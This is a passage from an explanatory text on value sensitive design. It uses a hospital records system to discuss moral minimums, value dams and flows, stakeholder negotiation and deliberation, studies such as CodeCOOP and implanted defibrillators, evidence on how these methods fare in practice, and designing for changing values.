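He prefers direct trade-offs at the last step because exchanging one value for another is usually acceptable once every remaining design meets the moral minimums. Direct trade-offs also avoid the problems of putting a price on values and the complicated comparisons that maximin requires.

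In the hospital, the team might begin with two obligations. Somebody must check every case where a person who isn't treating a patient opens her notes, and a doctor in an emergency must be able to see allergies and medication within thirty seconds. Suppose both correspond to a score of 6. A fails because the doctor may wait minutes for a colleague's approval. B fails because its log fills with thousands of ordinary entries, and the privacy officer can check only a sample. At the second step the programmers invent C, which meets both obligations, so the team chooses it without having to weigh confidentiality against speed.

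Other minimums would have led elsewhere:

| Minimum for confidentiality | Minimum for speed | Designs left | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | C | Chooses C |
| 5 | 5 | B and C | Chooses C, which is at least as good on both values |
| 6 | 3 | A and C | Weighs A against C |
| 8 | 6 | None | Looks for another design, then decides whether to build one |

In the third row, the team needs an exchange rate between speed and confidentiality. If a speed point is worth *w* confidentiality points, A is worth 9 + 3*w* and C is worth 7 + 6*w*, so C is better if *w* is more than two-thirds. Patients and doctors could then discuss whether a speed point is worth more than that to them.

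The table also shows how much the procedure depends on its first step. Van de Poel's advice to use only uncontroversial obligations guards against arbitrary minimums, but an obligation can seem uncontroversial because its critics are not taking part. Many refrigeration engineers thought it obvious that a coolant must not burn, until Greenpeace questioned it. The advice also tends to keep the minimums low, which leaves more for the team to settle by trade-offs.

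Suppose that in a trial of C, doctors press the override so often that the privacy officer can't keep up, and the team lowers the design's confidentiality score to 5. With minimums of 6, the moral opportunity set is empty again. For a new product, van de Poel's question of whether to build it at all is a good one, and the answer may be no. The question is harder to answer for a hospital that needs some way of keeping records, because if it cancels the project it keeps its old system, which may be worse on both values.

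The hospital could first reduce the project's scope by having the override open only a patient's allergies, medication and recent treatment. A curious doctor would then learn much less from it, and an emergency doctor would usually still see what she needs. If this version failed too, the hospital could use whichever system came closest to passing, tell patients which obligation it could not yet meet, and keep looking for a better design, as Marcus's principle requires. Lowering the minimum to 5 would let C pass, but doctors would go on opening the same records.

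## Settling disagreements between stakeholders

Suppose patients can see a list of who has opened their records, but the list gives only each employee's role. A patients' group wants names as well, so that patients can tell whether the billing clerk who opened their record is a neighbour. Some nurses want to stay anonymous because patients have threatened them. Even if the two sides understand each other, the design team still has to decide what the list shows. Friedman and colleagues count resolving such tensions among the areas where value sensitive design (VSD) most needs new methods.

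### Value dams and flows

VSD researchers have developed one technique specifically for narrowing a design when people want different things. A *value dam* is a feature or policy that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes, and a *value flow* is one that a large share wants for value reasons. The team proceeds in four steps:

1. It divides the design into features and policies that people can judge one at a time.
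2. It asks stakeholders how strongly they want or oppose each one, and why.
3. It drops every option that more than a set share of them strongly opposes.
4. Among the options that remain, it favours those that many people want.

Researchers have usually set the threshold for a dam at about 7 to 10%, as a rule of thumb. Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open research question. For flows, they mention only "a good percentage".

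Friedman and Hendry advise against asking people to balance values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust. They have had more success asking people to rate statements about a particular feature from 1 to 5, such as "I would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply to a question". These statements are easier to answer, but they don't directly measure opposition to the feature. An employee may trust anonymous replies less and still be glad that shy colleagues can post them, so a team looking for value dams (features that some stakeholders strongly oppose) also has to ask people whether they oppose the feature.

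### A company's code library

In 2007 Jessica Miller, Friedman and two colleagues published a study of CodeCOOP, a system in which employees of a large software company could share code and ask each other questions. A programmer may build a reputation there by posting good code, or damage it by asking a silly question. The team investigated these worries before building the system, then used dams and flows to choose features together with company policies.

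CodeCOOP allowed anonymous posts and reported how often people used its contents. From this count, a programmer could see that her code was useful without learning who had searched for it. A log of searchers' names would have given her more detailed credit, but it would also have shown her, and perhaps her manager, which colleagues couldn't solve the problem themselves. The team also considered whether and how managers should reward contributors in annual performance reviews. This policy matters as much as the software, since few people would post anonymously if only signed posts counted towards a pay rise.

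In a contribution to Friedman and Hendry's book, Janet Davis compares CodeCOOP with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge within an organisation. BlueReach's designers treated reputation mainly as an incentive to share. Researchers found only after a disappointing launch that people were staying away because they feared for their reputations. CodeCOOP's launch succeeded, but the systems may have differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that dams and flows explain the different results. Even so, BlueReach's designers might have discovered this fear by asking employees before the launch.

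### Heart patients and tracked teenagers

In 2008 researchers showed that someone with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one model of implanted defibrillator by radio and make it give its wearer a large shock. A password would keep strangers out, but it could also keep out a hospital that needed to switch the device off before an emergency operation. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, asked patients at a Boston clinic about eight ways of handling this tension. They analysed interviews with 13 patients, whose average age was 68, and could classify the likes and dislikes of 11:

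| System | Liked it | Disliked it | Would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet with a password | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo of a password | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks strangers while the patient wears it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same wristband, which also calls an ambulance and warns of magnets | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The same wristband with an extra function the patient picks | 0 | 4 | 1 |
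| Implant that opens access when it senses an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Patients' reasons for objecting were often personal. A Jewish patient said that she associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps. One objection to the bracelet was that it would make the wearer feel like an invalid. Several patients worried that a hospital might not have the right scanner or lamp.

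With only 11 patients, two objections are enough to make a dam at any threshold from 7 to 10%. This would rule out seven of the eight systems, including the wristband that calls an ambulance, which more patients liked than any other system. Only the device held by medical staff would remain, and eight of the 11 patients did not actively like it. None of them objected to it, but in a sample this small, that result is compatible with about a quarter of all such patients objecting.

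Denning and colleagues changed the method instead of accepting this result. They reasoned that every patient should have at least one option she doesn't dislike. They started with the staff-held device and looked for systems to add that appealed to different people. Adding the wristband that calls an ambulance gave seven of the 11 patients something they liked. They next added the ultraviolet tattoo, which only two patients liked, because those two liked neither of the first two systems. The emergency-sensing implant was slightly more popular, but mostly with people who already liked the staff-held device. With all three systems, nine of the 11 patients had one they liked, and the other two liked none of the eight systems.

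Offering patients a choice works because a tattoo troubles most people only if they have to get one. Strong opposition to *having* a feature is a reason not to impose it, but a much weaker reason not to offer it to others. But the choice creates problems for emergency staff, who were not interviewed and would have to work out which of three systems an unconscious patient had. Denning and colleagues warn that systems that are slower to use can make patients less safe. In a follow-up in *CPS*, Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014) studied medical providers instead of patients.

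For the third study, *Parenting from the Pocket*, Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010) interviewed nine teenagers and a parent of each about phones that let parents monitor teenagers. They used dams to rule out conditions for sharing data, which is more precise than ruling out a whole feature. Parents and teenagers were both much more concerned about a phone reporting a teenager's mood than her location. Their concern also depended on whether there was an emergency and whether the teenager knew the phone was reporting. Czeskis and colleagues concluded that such a system should protect this information in ordinary life and release it immediately, as appropriate, in an emergency. The hospital's emergency button follows the same pattern.

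The teenagers and their parents mostly agreed about how much the teenager should share, and where they didn't, the teenager was usually willing to share more than the parent wanted. The researchers had expected teenagers to want more secrecy than their parents would allow. But these families had volunteered together and presumably got on fairly well. A teenager who is frightened of her father would be unlikely to join him in a study of whether he should track her.

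### Nine objections in a hundred

Suppose the hospital's team asks 100 people whether the list should name employees, and 70 want names, 9 strongly oppose them and 21 have no strong view. If the method's threshold for strong opposition is 8%, the team drops the feature.

If the 100 people are a random sample of a much larger group, the 95% confidence interval for strong opposition runs from about 5% to 16%, so the true share could be well below the threshold or twice as high. If two of the nine opponents had been on holiday, opposition would have been 7 out of 98, and the names would have stayed. The team would have to ask about 3,100 people to measure a 9% share to within one percentage point. The risk of error grows when the team tests many features. If 5% of the whole group strongly opposes each of 20 features, samples of 100 will on average put about one feature over the threshold by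 chance.

The result also depends on who is in the sample, and a larger sample would not fix that. If the 100 people were 95 employees and five patients, all five patients could strongly oppose a feature and it would still pass with 5% opposition. The team should therefore calculate the share opposed separately for each group, though this gives small groups great power and makes each figure less certain. The figures would still leave out people nobody asked, including patients who avoid the hospital because they don't trust it. Czeskis and colleagues partly addressed the problem of missing perspectives by asking teenagers to answer first as someone whose own phone reports to a parent, then as that person's friend. The hospital could similarly ask a nurse to answer as a patient, but this doesn't replace asking patients who have been harmed.

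Whether nine people should be able to veto what seventy support depends on why the nine object. If they are all nurses whom patients have threatened, their objection deserves great weight because their physical safety is at stake. It deserves none if they are clerks who like to browse records, and a hospital that applied the veto mechanically would let them block the feature that could catch them. The veto can also fail to protect people when too few are at risk. Perhaps only two people in the sample have violent former partners on the staff. A feature that showed those partners their addresses would pass easily, although it could get the two people killed. Moral minimums protect them because a minimum applies regardless of how many people ask for it.

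The rule also favours whatever already exists. Leaving names off the list is also an option, and perhaps 12 of the 70 supporters would strongly oppose it. Both versions of the list would then be dams, and having no list might be one too. A team that counts opposition only to new features never notices this.

Dams and flows make more sense as a way to find out whom to talk to next. Here, talking with the nine could produce a third option, in which the list shows roles and a patient who suspects something can ask the privacy officer to check whether the person had a legitimate reason. The team would then have to put that option to both groups, because the patients may not trust the officer.

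### UrbanSim and arguments over a city

If 10% of people could veto a city plan, hardly any plan would be approved, because almost every new road, railway or building ban has that many determined opponents. UrbanSim's designers therefore kept contested options and built a simulation that people with opposed values could all use to argue their case.

Friedman and colleagues explain that the project's own commitments to fairness, accountability and democracy governed how the simulation worked, while its users could argue for aims such as open space or room for business.

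Users work with *indicators*, figures that each summarise one aspect of a forecast, such as the acres of countryside that become urban each year, how concentrated poor households are in certain areas, or the share of journeys made by public transport. A web page groups the indicators under economic, environmental and social values. A builder and a conservationist can run the same plan for a new motorway and choose different indicators to see what each of them stands to gain or lose. They no longer need rival forecasts, though they will probably still disagree about the motorway.

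This only helps if both sides trust the forecast. The team published its source code, its plans and its list of known faults. A real traffic light in the laboratory turned red whenever the software failed a test, and anyone could see a copy of it online. The simulation represents households, businesses and developers making decisions, which outsiders can follow more easily than abstract equations. To check it, the team started it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and ran it forward to 1994. The predicted and actual job densities had a correlation of 0.917, where 1 would be a perfect match. But many jobs probably stayed in place for those 14 years, so a forecast of no change might also have scored well.

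Separating the values doesn't make UrbanSim fully neutral. A developer who would rather settle matters privately with the mayor has reason to dislike a tool that supports public debate. Power also affects which concerns are measured. There is no obvious indicator for a neighbourhood's sense of community, so residents who fear losing it may sound vague in a meeting full of charts. The designers made it easy to add indicators, and Davis built a prototype that shows residents how regional policies would affect their own household. But people still have to request and program each new indicator, and elected officials can ignore all of them.

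The hospital could apply the idea by trying names on one ward and roles on another. Its team would count both threats against staff and cases of snooping that patients discovered, so that the results would cover each side's concern.

### Negotiation

In a negotiation, each side gives up something to get something it wants more. The nurses might accept the naming of billing and administrative staff, who rarely meet patients, if the hospital kept clinical staff anonymous. The patients' group might agree because its main worry was the neighbour in billing.

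Negotiation works best when there are several issues and the sides rank them differently, as here. Each side must also have something the other needs and some assurance that the other will keep its word. Negotiation works badly when there is only one issue or when a concession would violate someone's rights. For example, no improvement to the waiting room would compensate a nurse for a violent patient learning her full name.

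In a bargain, the side that can more easily do without an agreement has more power and can demand more. Senior surgeons can threaten to keep using paper notes, but a patient who needs dialysis three times a week can't threaten to go elsewhere, especially if the hospital is the only one in the area. A deal may also harm people who had no part in negotiating it. For example, the hospital and an insurer could both gain by sharing diagnoses, to the detriment of patients.

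A hospital can limit these effects by settling the moral minimums first and allowing bargaining only above them. It can also pay for the patients' group's own adviser. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a project's declared values help justify including less powerful people. If the hospital publicly committed the project to confidentiality, patients can appeal to that promise even though they have nothing to trade.

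### Deliberation and overlapping consensus

People who deliberate try to persuade one another with reasons and are willing to change their own minds, but they need not end up with the same view of life. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for agreement on principles of justice among citizens with different religious and philosophical beliefs, each of whom supports the principles for their own moral reasons. He contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democratic society, so applying his idea to one hospital's software is a stretch, though a useful one.

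In the hospital, the participants might all accept the norm that nobody should open a record without a reason they would be willing to give the patient. A religious nurse could support it because she regards what patients tell her as a sacred trust, a manager because patients who feel safe reveal more of their symptoms, and the patients' group because it believes people should control their own information. They don't have to agree on why privacy matters. Because each has their own reason to support the norm, it should survive a change of director better than a bargain would.

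Deliberation suits disputes where people have time, will meet again and disagree more about reasons than about money. People who agree on a norm may still disagree once the team turns it into a specific requirement. Everyone in the hospital could endorse "a reason she would be willing to give" and then disagree about whether the nurse must give that reason under her own name. A team can test a consensus by writing down the resulting requirement and asking whether everyone still agrees.

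Power is harder to see in a seemingly unanimous decision than in a bargain, because some people may have been afraid to object. A ward clerk may nod only because the director is watching, which leaves the disagreement unresolved. The blog Eight to Late (2011) argues that the remedies Klein and Hirschheim proposed for debates over system design won't work unless people feel safe enough to say what they think. These remedies include *nominal groups*, in which people usually write down their ideas alone before discussing them, and *constructive controversy*, in which they deliberately argue opposing positions.

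The hospital could let clerks and patients meet first without managers and then send several delegates with a written position, so that no one has to defend it alone. Anonymous comments, as in CodeCOOP, also help, although nobody can ask the critics what they meant. People without formal authority can also dominate a meeting if they are used to committees, and patients who are ill, work nights or speak little of the language may not come at all.

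### Structured argument

Participants can also set out their reasoning in a fixed form. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin provided a well-known one, which separates a claim from the facts that support it, from the general principle that connects the two, and from the exceptions that would defeat it. For the patients' group, it might look like this:

| Part | The case for names |
|---|---|
| Claim | The list should name every employee who opens a record |
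| Facts | Patients can't recognise a snooping neighbour from the words "billing clerk" |
| Principle | A person should be able to find out who has read private information about her |
| Exception | Unless naming the employee would put her in danger |

Written down like this, the dispute is narrower than it seemed. Many nurses would accept the principle, and the patients' group might accept the exception. They would still need to settle how often naming someone is dangerous and who decides when it is. The first question is partly factual, and the hospital can investigate that part in its incident reports. The table also helps people notice which of the four kinds of disagreement about values they are having.

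The form is most useful when stakeholders have mixed up questions of fact with questions of value, or when a later team will need to know why the list looks as it does. It doesn't show how to weigh danger to a nurse against protection for a patient, so stakeholders who accept the same facts and principles but weigh them differently need one of the other methods.

Whoever holds the evidence has an advantage. The hospital holds the access logs, so a patient who says that snooping is common can't prove it unless the hospital lets her or an independent auditor see them. The burden of proof can also decide the outcome before discussion begins. If names stay off the list until patients prove they need them, uncertainty favours the staff. It favours the patients if names are included unless nurses prove a danger. The participants should therefore agree on the burden of proof first and count what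 people report from experience as evidence, so that educated managers with data don't always prevail over frightened patients.

### Leaving the choice to each user

When people want different things, designers can sometimes let each person choose instead of finding one answer for everyone. For example, each patient can decide whether the hospital texts her about appointments, because her choice hardly affects anyone else. The three options for heart patients follow the same logic. Individual choice works when the options can exist side by side, users understand them, and the effects fall mainly on the person who chooses.

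The dispute about names does not meet the last condition. If patients could switch names on, they would be deciding for the nurses, and a snooping nurse would hide her name if given the choice. Tracking apps have the same problem. When Bob's phone reports its surroundings to his parents, they also learn what his friend Alice is doing, though neither she nor her parents chose the app.

Who counts as "the user" also matters. *Circle of Trust* describes an app of the same name, which its designers tested with 17 pairs of parents and children. Most participants preferred it to existing parental controls, particularly those who valued privacy, trust, freedom and a balance of power. Those who valued transparency and control preferred the existing apps. If both kinds were sold, parents would usually make the choice. *Matter of Control or Safety*, a survey of 215 parents and their teenagers, found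 that parents who allowed their children little autonomy were the most likely to use monitoring apps. Offering both kinds would therefore help these teenagers least.

The same survey linked more parental control to more online risks, but the control may not have caused them. Parents may tighten control after something has gone wrong, and teenagers who had suffered harm online were more likely to be monitored. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) adds that restrictive monitoring reduces teenagers' autonomy and damages trust. It also notes that teenagers in foster care often have no parent closely involved in their online safety, so a design that relies on a parent's choice may leave them unprotected.

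Adults can lack a real choice too. Friedman and Hendry point out that people may be subtly coerced when there is only one reasonable way to get a service they need. If the hospital offers online test results only to patients who agree to share their records with researchers, a patient who lives two hours away may agree without wanting to.

Other people can also force a patient to change her privacy settings. A woman with cancer could set the list on her phone to leave out the oncology department, so that her husband wouldn't see it. But if he controls what she does with the phone, he can make her change the setting. And if only patients with something to hide use the setting, he can infer that she is hiding something when he finds it switched on. She would be safer if no patient's phone showed department names and everyone had to ask for the full list in person.

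## How the methods fare in practice and after release

Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether a hospital that spends months on interviews, scenarios and workshops will get a better records system as a result. Van de Poel writes that there seem to be few good examples in which a team applied design for values from start to finish, with several values involved, and someone then evaluated the result systematically. He adds that no good methods exist for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended. Researchers have also paid more attention to the early stages, such as finding and specifying values, than to building, running and maintaining the product.

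### What reviews of the research found

In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) collected the academic literature on VSD from 1996 to 2016 and were able to read 219 publications. Of these, 106 belonged to neighbouring fields and used none of VSD's three kinds of investigation. Another 63 only analysed what particular values mean, 22 developed individual methods, and 11 proposed extensions to the approach. The remaining 17 were projects that developed a technology using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations together. These include the cookie project, the code-sharing system CodeCOOP and the study of phones that monitor teenagers.

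Even these projects often lacked specific methods. Sixteen began with the conceptual investigation, and only four reported moving back and forth between investigations, as recommended in VSD. Three described a specific way of finding stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one of them addressed this with a repeatable method, value dams and flows.

These counts depend on what researchers reported, and a short conference paper may leave out a lot. They also miss any company that used VSD but published nothing. Winkler and Spiekermann helped develop value-based engineering, which competes with VSD, but they list all 17 projects, so anyone can check their classification. More importantly, they counted steps rather than results. A team could carry out all three investigations and still build a records system that doctors hate using and unauthorized people can easily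 read.

Software engineers have paid these questions less attention than VSD researchers have. Perera, Mougouei and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications*, classified 1,350 papers from four leading conferences and journals between 2015 and 2018. Two raters compared each paper's title, abstract and keywords with the 58 specific values in a version of Schwartz's theory. In a pilot study, the raters had noticed that almost any paper could count as helpful to somebody, so they classed a paper as relevant only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software. They found that 16% of the papers were relevant and that 60% of the values had no relevant paper.

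The 16% includes work that would not help the hospital much, such as a website that supports newcomers to open-source projects, which the raters classed under helpfulness. On the other hand, Schwartz's theory covers pleasure and tradition as well as equality and privacy, and it isn't obvious that software engineers should study all of these. The raters agreed closely, but Perera and colleagues measured agreement after the raters had discussed their differences, so the result is little evidence of how clear the categories were.

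The existing research is scattered across many institutions and authors. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) surveys 51 studies, from 78 institutions, on turning values into something software teams can work with. Seventy-one of those institutions contributed to only one study, and no author wrote more than two. Few researchers seem to have worked on the problem long enough to test a method, revise it and test it again.

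### E-scooters in Melbourne

*Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (Kegalle, Salim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VSD to apps that affect physical places, such as those for home rentals and food delivery. The researchers tried their version on shared e-scooters in Melbourne, where badly parked scooters can trip people who have never used the app.

The team first listed possible stakeholders from academic studies, local news, policy documents and accident reports, then analysed three months of scooter trip data to decide whom to put first. Trips tended to start and end within ten metres of a footpath or, less often, a cycle lane, and few did so near public transport stops, businesses or offices. The team therefore gave pedestrians and cyclists priority over transport operators and local businesses, and added the councils that regulate the service. They then interviewed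 23 people for about half an hour each: six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and an employee of a scooter company.

Asking people about particular encounters in the street produced details that questions about the app would probably have missed. A cyclist complained that he couldn't tell whether scooters were about to turn, but a rider who takes a hand off the handlebar to signal may lose her balance. One rider's scooter shut down because she had unknowingly entered a no-riding zone. Local law requires helmets, so the company attached one to each scooter, but a cyclist who had wanted to try a scooter was put off by having to share a helmet that hangs outdoors in all weather.

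Kegalle and colleagues propose turn indicators, brighter lights, a warning before restricted zones and directions to the nearest parking place, but they built and tested none of these, and no product changed as a result of their work. Melbourne announced a ban on hire scooters in 2024. The researchers make the plausible but untested suggestion that the app contributed to the clutter that led to the ban, because it showed parking zones on a map without guiding riders to them.

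They also believe that they would have overlooked some groups, such as residents near busy parking spots, if they had not focused on shared space. However, no second team carried out an ordinary stakeholder analysis for comparison, and residents are an obvious group to consider. None of the six pedestrians in their own sample was over 34, although a scooter lying across the pavement is presumably worst for people who are frail or blind.

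### Cards for designers of AI products

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies a toolkit for designers sketching ideas for an AI product. The toolkit combined a guide to eight things AI can do, such as forecasting or generating, with 24 cards that each link a value to possible harms. Thirty designers watched two videos about the first version and, on a scale from 1 to 7, rated it an average of 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it.

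The reasons for this gap are probably the study's most useful finding for anyone who wants such methods to spread. Twenty-six of the 30 hesitated because using the toolkit, a separate website, meant leaving the programs they normally work in. Twenty-one doubted the sliders for scoring an idea on each value. One asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" The team moved the cards to an online whiteboard that many designers already use, dropped the sliders, and added a blank chart on which designers could place an idea in relation to two values.

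Twelve designers then used the new version for about 45 minutes each, explaining their thinking to a researcher as they worked. One had sketched an AI that suggests a break whenever it detects that a student is stressed. After placing the autonomy card next to another, the designer concluded that the feature took the decision away from the student, and restructured the whole idea. Another, who had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood, added a shared feed for everyone. Eleven of the 12 came up with specific features to support a value only after using the cards.

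Designers' ideas changed during the sessions, but no shipped product did. It is unclear how much of the change was due to the cards, because there was no comparison group and the instructions already asked designers to build their ideas around values such as autonomy or inclusivity. Talking a researcher through the task for 45 minutes may also have led designers to reconsider their ideas.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who encountered the harms in the first ten minutes made more substantial revisions than those who encountered them later, 3.26 on average against 1.84. But the designers moved through the cards at their own pace, so the more reflective ones may have encountered the harms sooner. The figures also can't be plain averages of revisions per person, because whole-number counts from 12 or fewer people cannot average 3.26 or 1.84.

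### Why companies rarely use the methods

Many software companies now use *agile development*, in which a team works in short cycles and begins each one by taking the most important items from a ranked list, the *backlog*. In theory this suits VSD well, since both approaches are iterative and involve stakeholders throughout. Winkler suggests that teams could keep a "value backlog" and use VSD's three investigations to fill it.

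In practice, he argues, managers adopted agile development because it promised faster results, and developers now have to meet deadlines instead of following a set process. He cites studies in which developers were willing to look beyond a product's basic functions but lacked the time or authority to do so. Companies also tend to replace stakeholders with an on-site representative. For the hospital's supplier, that might mean one manager from the IT department speaking for every patient.

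Agile teams also treat the items on their list as independent, but items that serve conflicting values affect one another. Suppose the supplier delivers the duty-roster check in March and the emergency button in June. Each item is finished on time, but for three months a doctor from another ward can't open the record of an unconscious patient.

Ranking values is hard too. Winkler and Spiekermann have listed 355 values that might be relevant to a technology, and Winkler points out that VSD does not explicitly recommend any of its 17 methods for ranking them. He describes two methods from outside VSD. Oliver Burmeister ranks values by how often and with how much feeling people express them, which is simple but favours patients who speak up. In the *Best Worst Method*, experts choose the most and the least important value, rate the others against these two from 1 to 9, and calculate a weight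 for each. This is orderly, but critics object that it reduces all values to usefulness and so brings back the problems of a common scale.

Commercial pressure also affects designers personally. In *Value-based conflicts experienced by junior design professionals in collaborative practice*, Van Onselen, Valkenburg and Snelders (2020) interviewed 22 designers with Dutch design careers or training and analysed 32 conflicts from their early careers. In 11 of these conflicts, the largest group, time, cost or income clashed with the quality or meaning of the work. One designer remembered colleagues telling him "it's ok, it's good enough, just stop". Two freelancers ended a collaboration over quality, and one of them admitted he might have accepted the client's terms if he had needed the money. Six other conflicts concerned domineering seniors or people who cared more about status than collaboration.

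Only a few of these designers worked on software, and some were recalling events from more than a decade earlier. But the conflicts they described were about whether the designer had any say, and almost none resembled those in the literature on values in design, where a team weighs privacy against safety. Envisioning Cards can't help a junior programmer get another week to make the hospital's access log useful. Van Onselen and colleagues observe that most methods deal with conflicts between stakeholders and leave out the designer's own. IEEE 7000 partly addresses the problem by requiring executives to endorse the values, but organisations can choose whether to use it.

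Public bodies have a further difficulty because they must be able to justify their decisions to citizens who disagree. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) argue on conceptual grounds that VSD offers only limited justification for a government's binding decision to deploy a data-sharing system.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would compare the products of teams that use a method with those of similar teams that don't. *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design* (Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, 2024) describes a plan for something close to this for AI in the public sector, but reports no results. One group of developers would use a toolbox based on VSD and a control group would work without it. The researchers would interview participants before and after about their awareness of ethical issues, and a panel of experts in ethics and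 AI would then judge whether each finished system embodies the values defined at the start.

The second measure is much better than the first, since developers can become more aware of privacy and still build the same software as before. But if the control group never defines any values, the experts have nothing to judge its system against. Slingerland and colleagues could avoid this by giving both groups the same list of values, but then the control group would receive part of the treatment. It might be better to choose the outcomes in advance and not tell either group what they are.

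For hospital records, such a test might look like this:

1. A dozen or more teams receive the same brief and budget, and a lottery decides which of them use VSD. With only one team of each kind, the better product might just come from the better programmers.
2. The other teams get the same number of extra hours to spend on the design as they see fit. Otherwise the test could show only that more time produces better software.
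3. A third group gets a one-page checklist. If it does as well as VSD, hospitals can save themselves the workshops.
4. After six months of use, people who don't know which team built which system measure how often staff open records without a reason, how long an emergency doctor waits for a list of allergies, and how many patients hold something back from their doctor.

This would be expensive, and few hospitals would volunteer to run an experimental system. Researchers could start with student teams and invented records, but this would leave out the deadlines and managers that seem to stop companies from using the methods. They could also persuade a group of hospitals that is already replacing its software to introduce the new design in random order, and compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting.

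### Unforeseen uses and rebound effects

Even a product that did well in such a test could go wrong later. The philosopher Anders Albrechtslund has criticised VSD on the grounds that how people use a technology, rather than how it is designed, determines which values it realises. Van de Poel partly agrees but replies that design still affects what users can do. In the hospital, patients who can read their own records online have more control over their information. But an insurer might ask applicants to log in and show it their records before offering a price. A feature meant to protect patients would then help the insurer find out about them, even though the software had not changed.

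A *rebound effect* occurs when an improvement leads people to use something more, which cancels some or all of the benefit. If a new engine uses 20% less fuel per kilometre and its owner drives 25% further because each kilometre costs less, she burns as much fuel as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The same could happen with confidentiality. Suppose better training halves the share of patient records that staff open without good reason, but a faster search leads them to open twice as many records. About as many patients would have their privacy violated as before, even though the hospital would report that the rate of snooping had halved.

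### Five ways in which values change

Sometimes the product does what its designers intended, and people's values change. Van de Poel distinguishes five types of change that matter for design. The second column below uses his examples and some from *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023):

| What changes | Example | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became prominent in the later twentieth century | Patients begin to expect that old, cured illnesses will disappear from their records |
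| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once people living near wind turbines suffered from the noise | Nurses' mental health, once constant alerts wear them out |
| The priority of a value | Car makers came to give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists, and not just to people inside the car | Confidentiality gains on speed after a leak |
| The conception of a value | Google Glass raised questions of spatial privacy | Patients object to sensors in their rooms even when these store nothing |
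| The specification of a value | A safe plastic boat has to meet different requirements from a safe steel one | A face scan replaces staff cards, so "lock when the card is removed" no longer makes sense |

When people tried Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera, on a small scale, others felt that their privacy was invaded even when the device recorded nothing. Somebody sitting opposite a wearer at dinner, for example, could feel watched. Privacy in this setting therefore also concerned the space that people share. A designer who thought of privacy as control over personal data would have concentrated on when the camera recorded and who received the pictures, but better data storage would not have met this concern.

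The types overlap. Van der Weij and colleagues note that the change in car design could also count as a new specification of safety, one that includes bystanders. It also matters whether a value has changed or people have only discovered something that was already true. If values are what people have reason to value, the neighbours' health was a reason to build quieter turbines before anybody complained. A hospital that has ignored exhausted nurses for years can't excuse itself by saying that values have changed. A change in opinion also isn't necessarily a reason to change the software.

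### Designing for change

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend trying to anticipate the change with *techno-ethical scenarios*, which describe how a technology and people's moral views might develop together. A team starts from current moral views and imagines what controversies the technology could provoke and how they might end. For example, a patient currently decides alone who may see her record. If the hospital began to store whole genomes, her brother might object that her record also revealed his risk of disease, and the dispute might end with relatives sharing some of the control. Such scenarios take time and expertise, and the future may still turn out differently.

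A hospital can also learn from experience by trying the system on one ward before every clinic in the region depends on it, and by *monitoring* it afterwards. Van der Weij and colleagues mention ValueMonitor, a program that traces values in large collections of text, even where the texts don't name them. It could pick up a growing public concern, but it would miss patients who write nothing and stay away. Monitoring inside the hospital also has a drawback, because checking whether doctors misuse the emergency button means keeping a detailed record of what each doctor does. If the supplier's contract ends on delivery, there may be no money to act on the findings.

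An *adaptable* design is one that people can alter later. If the rules for access are in a settings file rather than scattered through the code, the hospital can tighten them in an afternoon. But a new director can loosen them just as quickly, and every extra setting gives the programmers more combinations to test. The hospital could make the rules harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by requiring the privacy officer's agreement before anyone widens access.

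*Flexibility in use* means that people can use the same product in different ways without altering it. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that its owner can adjust by hand. An owner who starts to care about the climate can turn it down, but one who doesn't can turn it up. Flexibility therefore serves whatever values users have, which is both a strength and a weakness. The same is true of the emergency button in design C, which combines the roster check with quick access in emergencies.

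The last strategy, *value robustness*, is to choose a design that would still be good enough if people ranked, understood or specified the values differently. The team lists several sets of values and looks for the design with the best average score across them. Suppose that design A (strict access), with 9 for confidentiality and 3 for speed, and design C, with 7 and 6, are both acceptable, and that the two scales are comparable. The weighted scores out of ten are then:

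| Priorities | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality counts double | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Both count equally | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Speed counts double | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.5 |

A hospital that now gives confidentiality double weight would prefer A, but C is the more robust choice because its score hardly changes when priorities do. Choosing C means accepting a slightly worse system today to guard against a change that may never happen. The result also depends on which futures the team includes. If the team added a fourth, in which confidentiality counted twenty times as much as speed, A would have the higher average.
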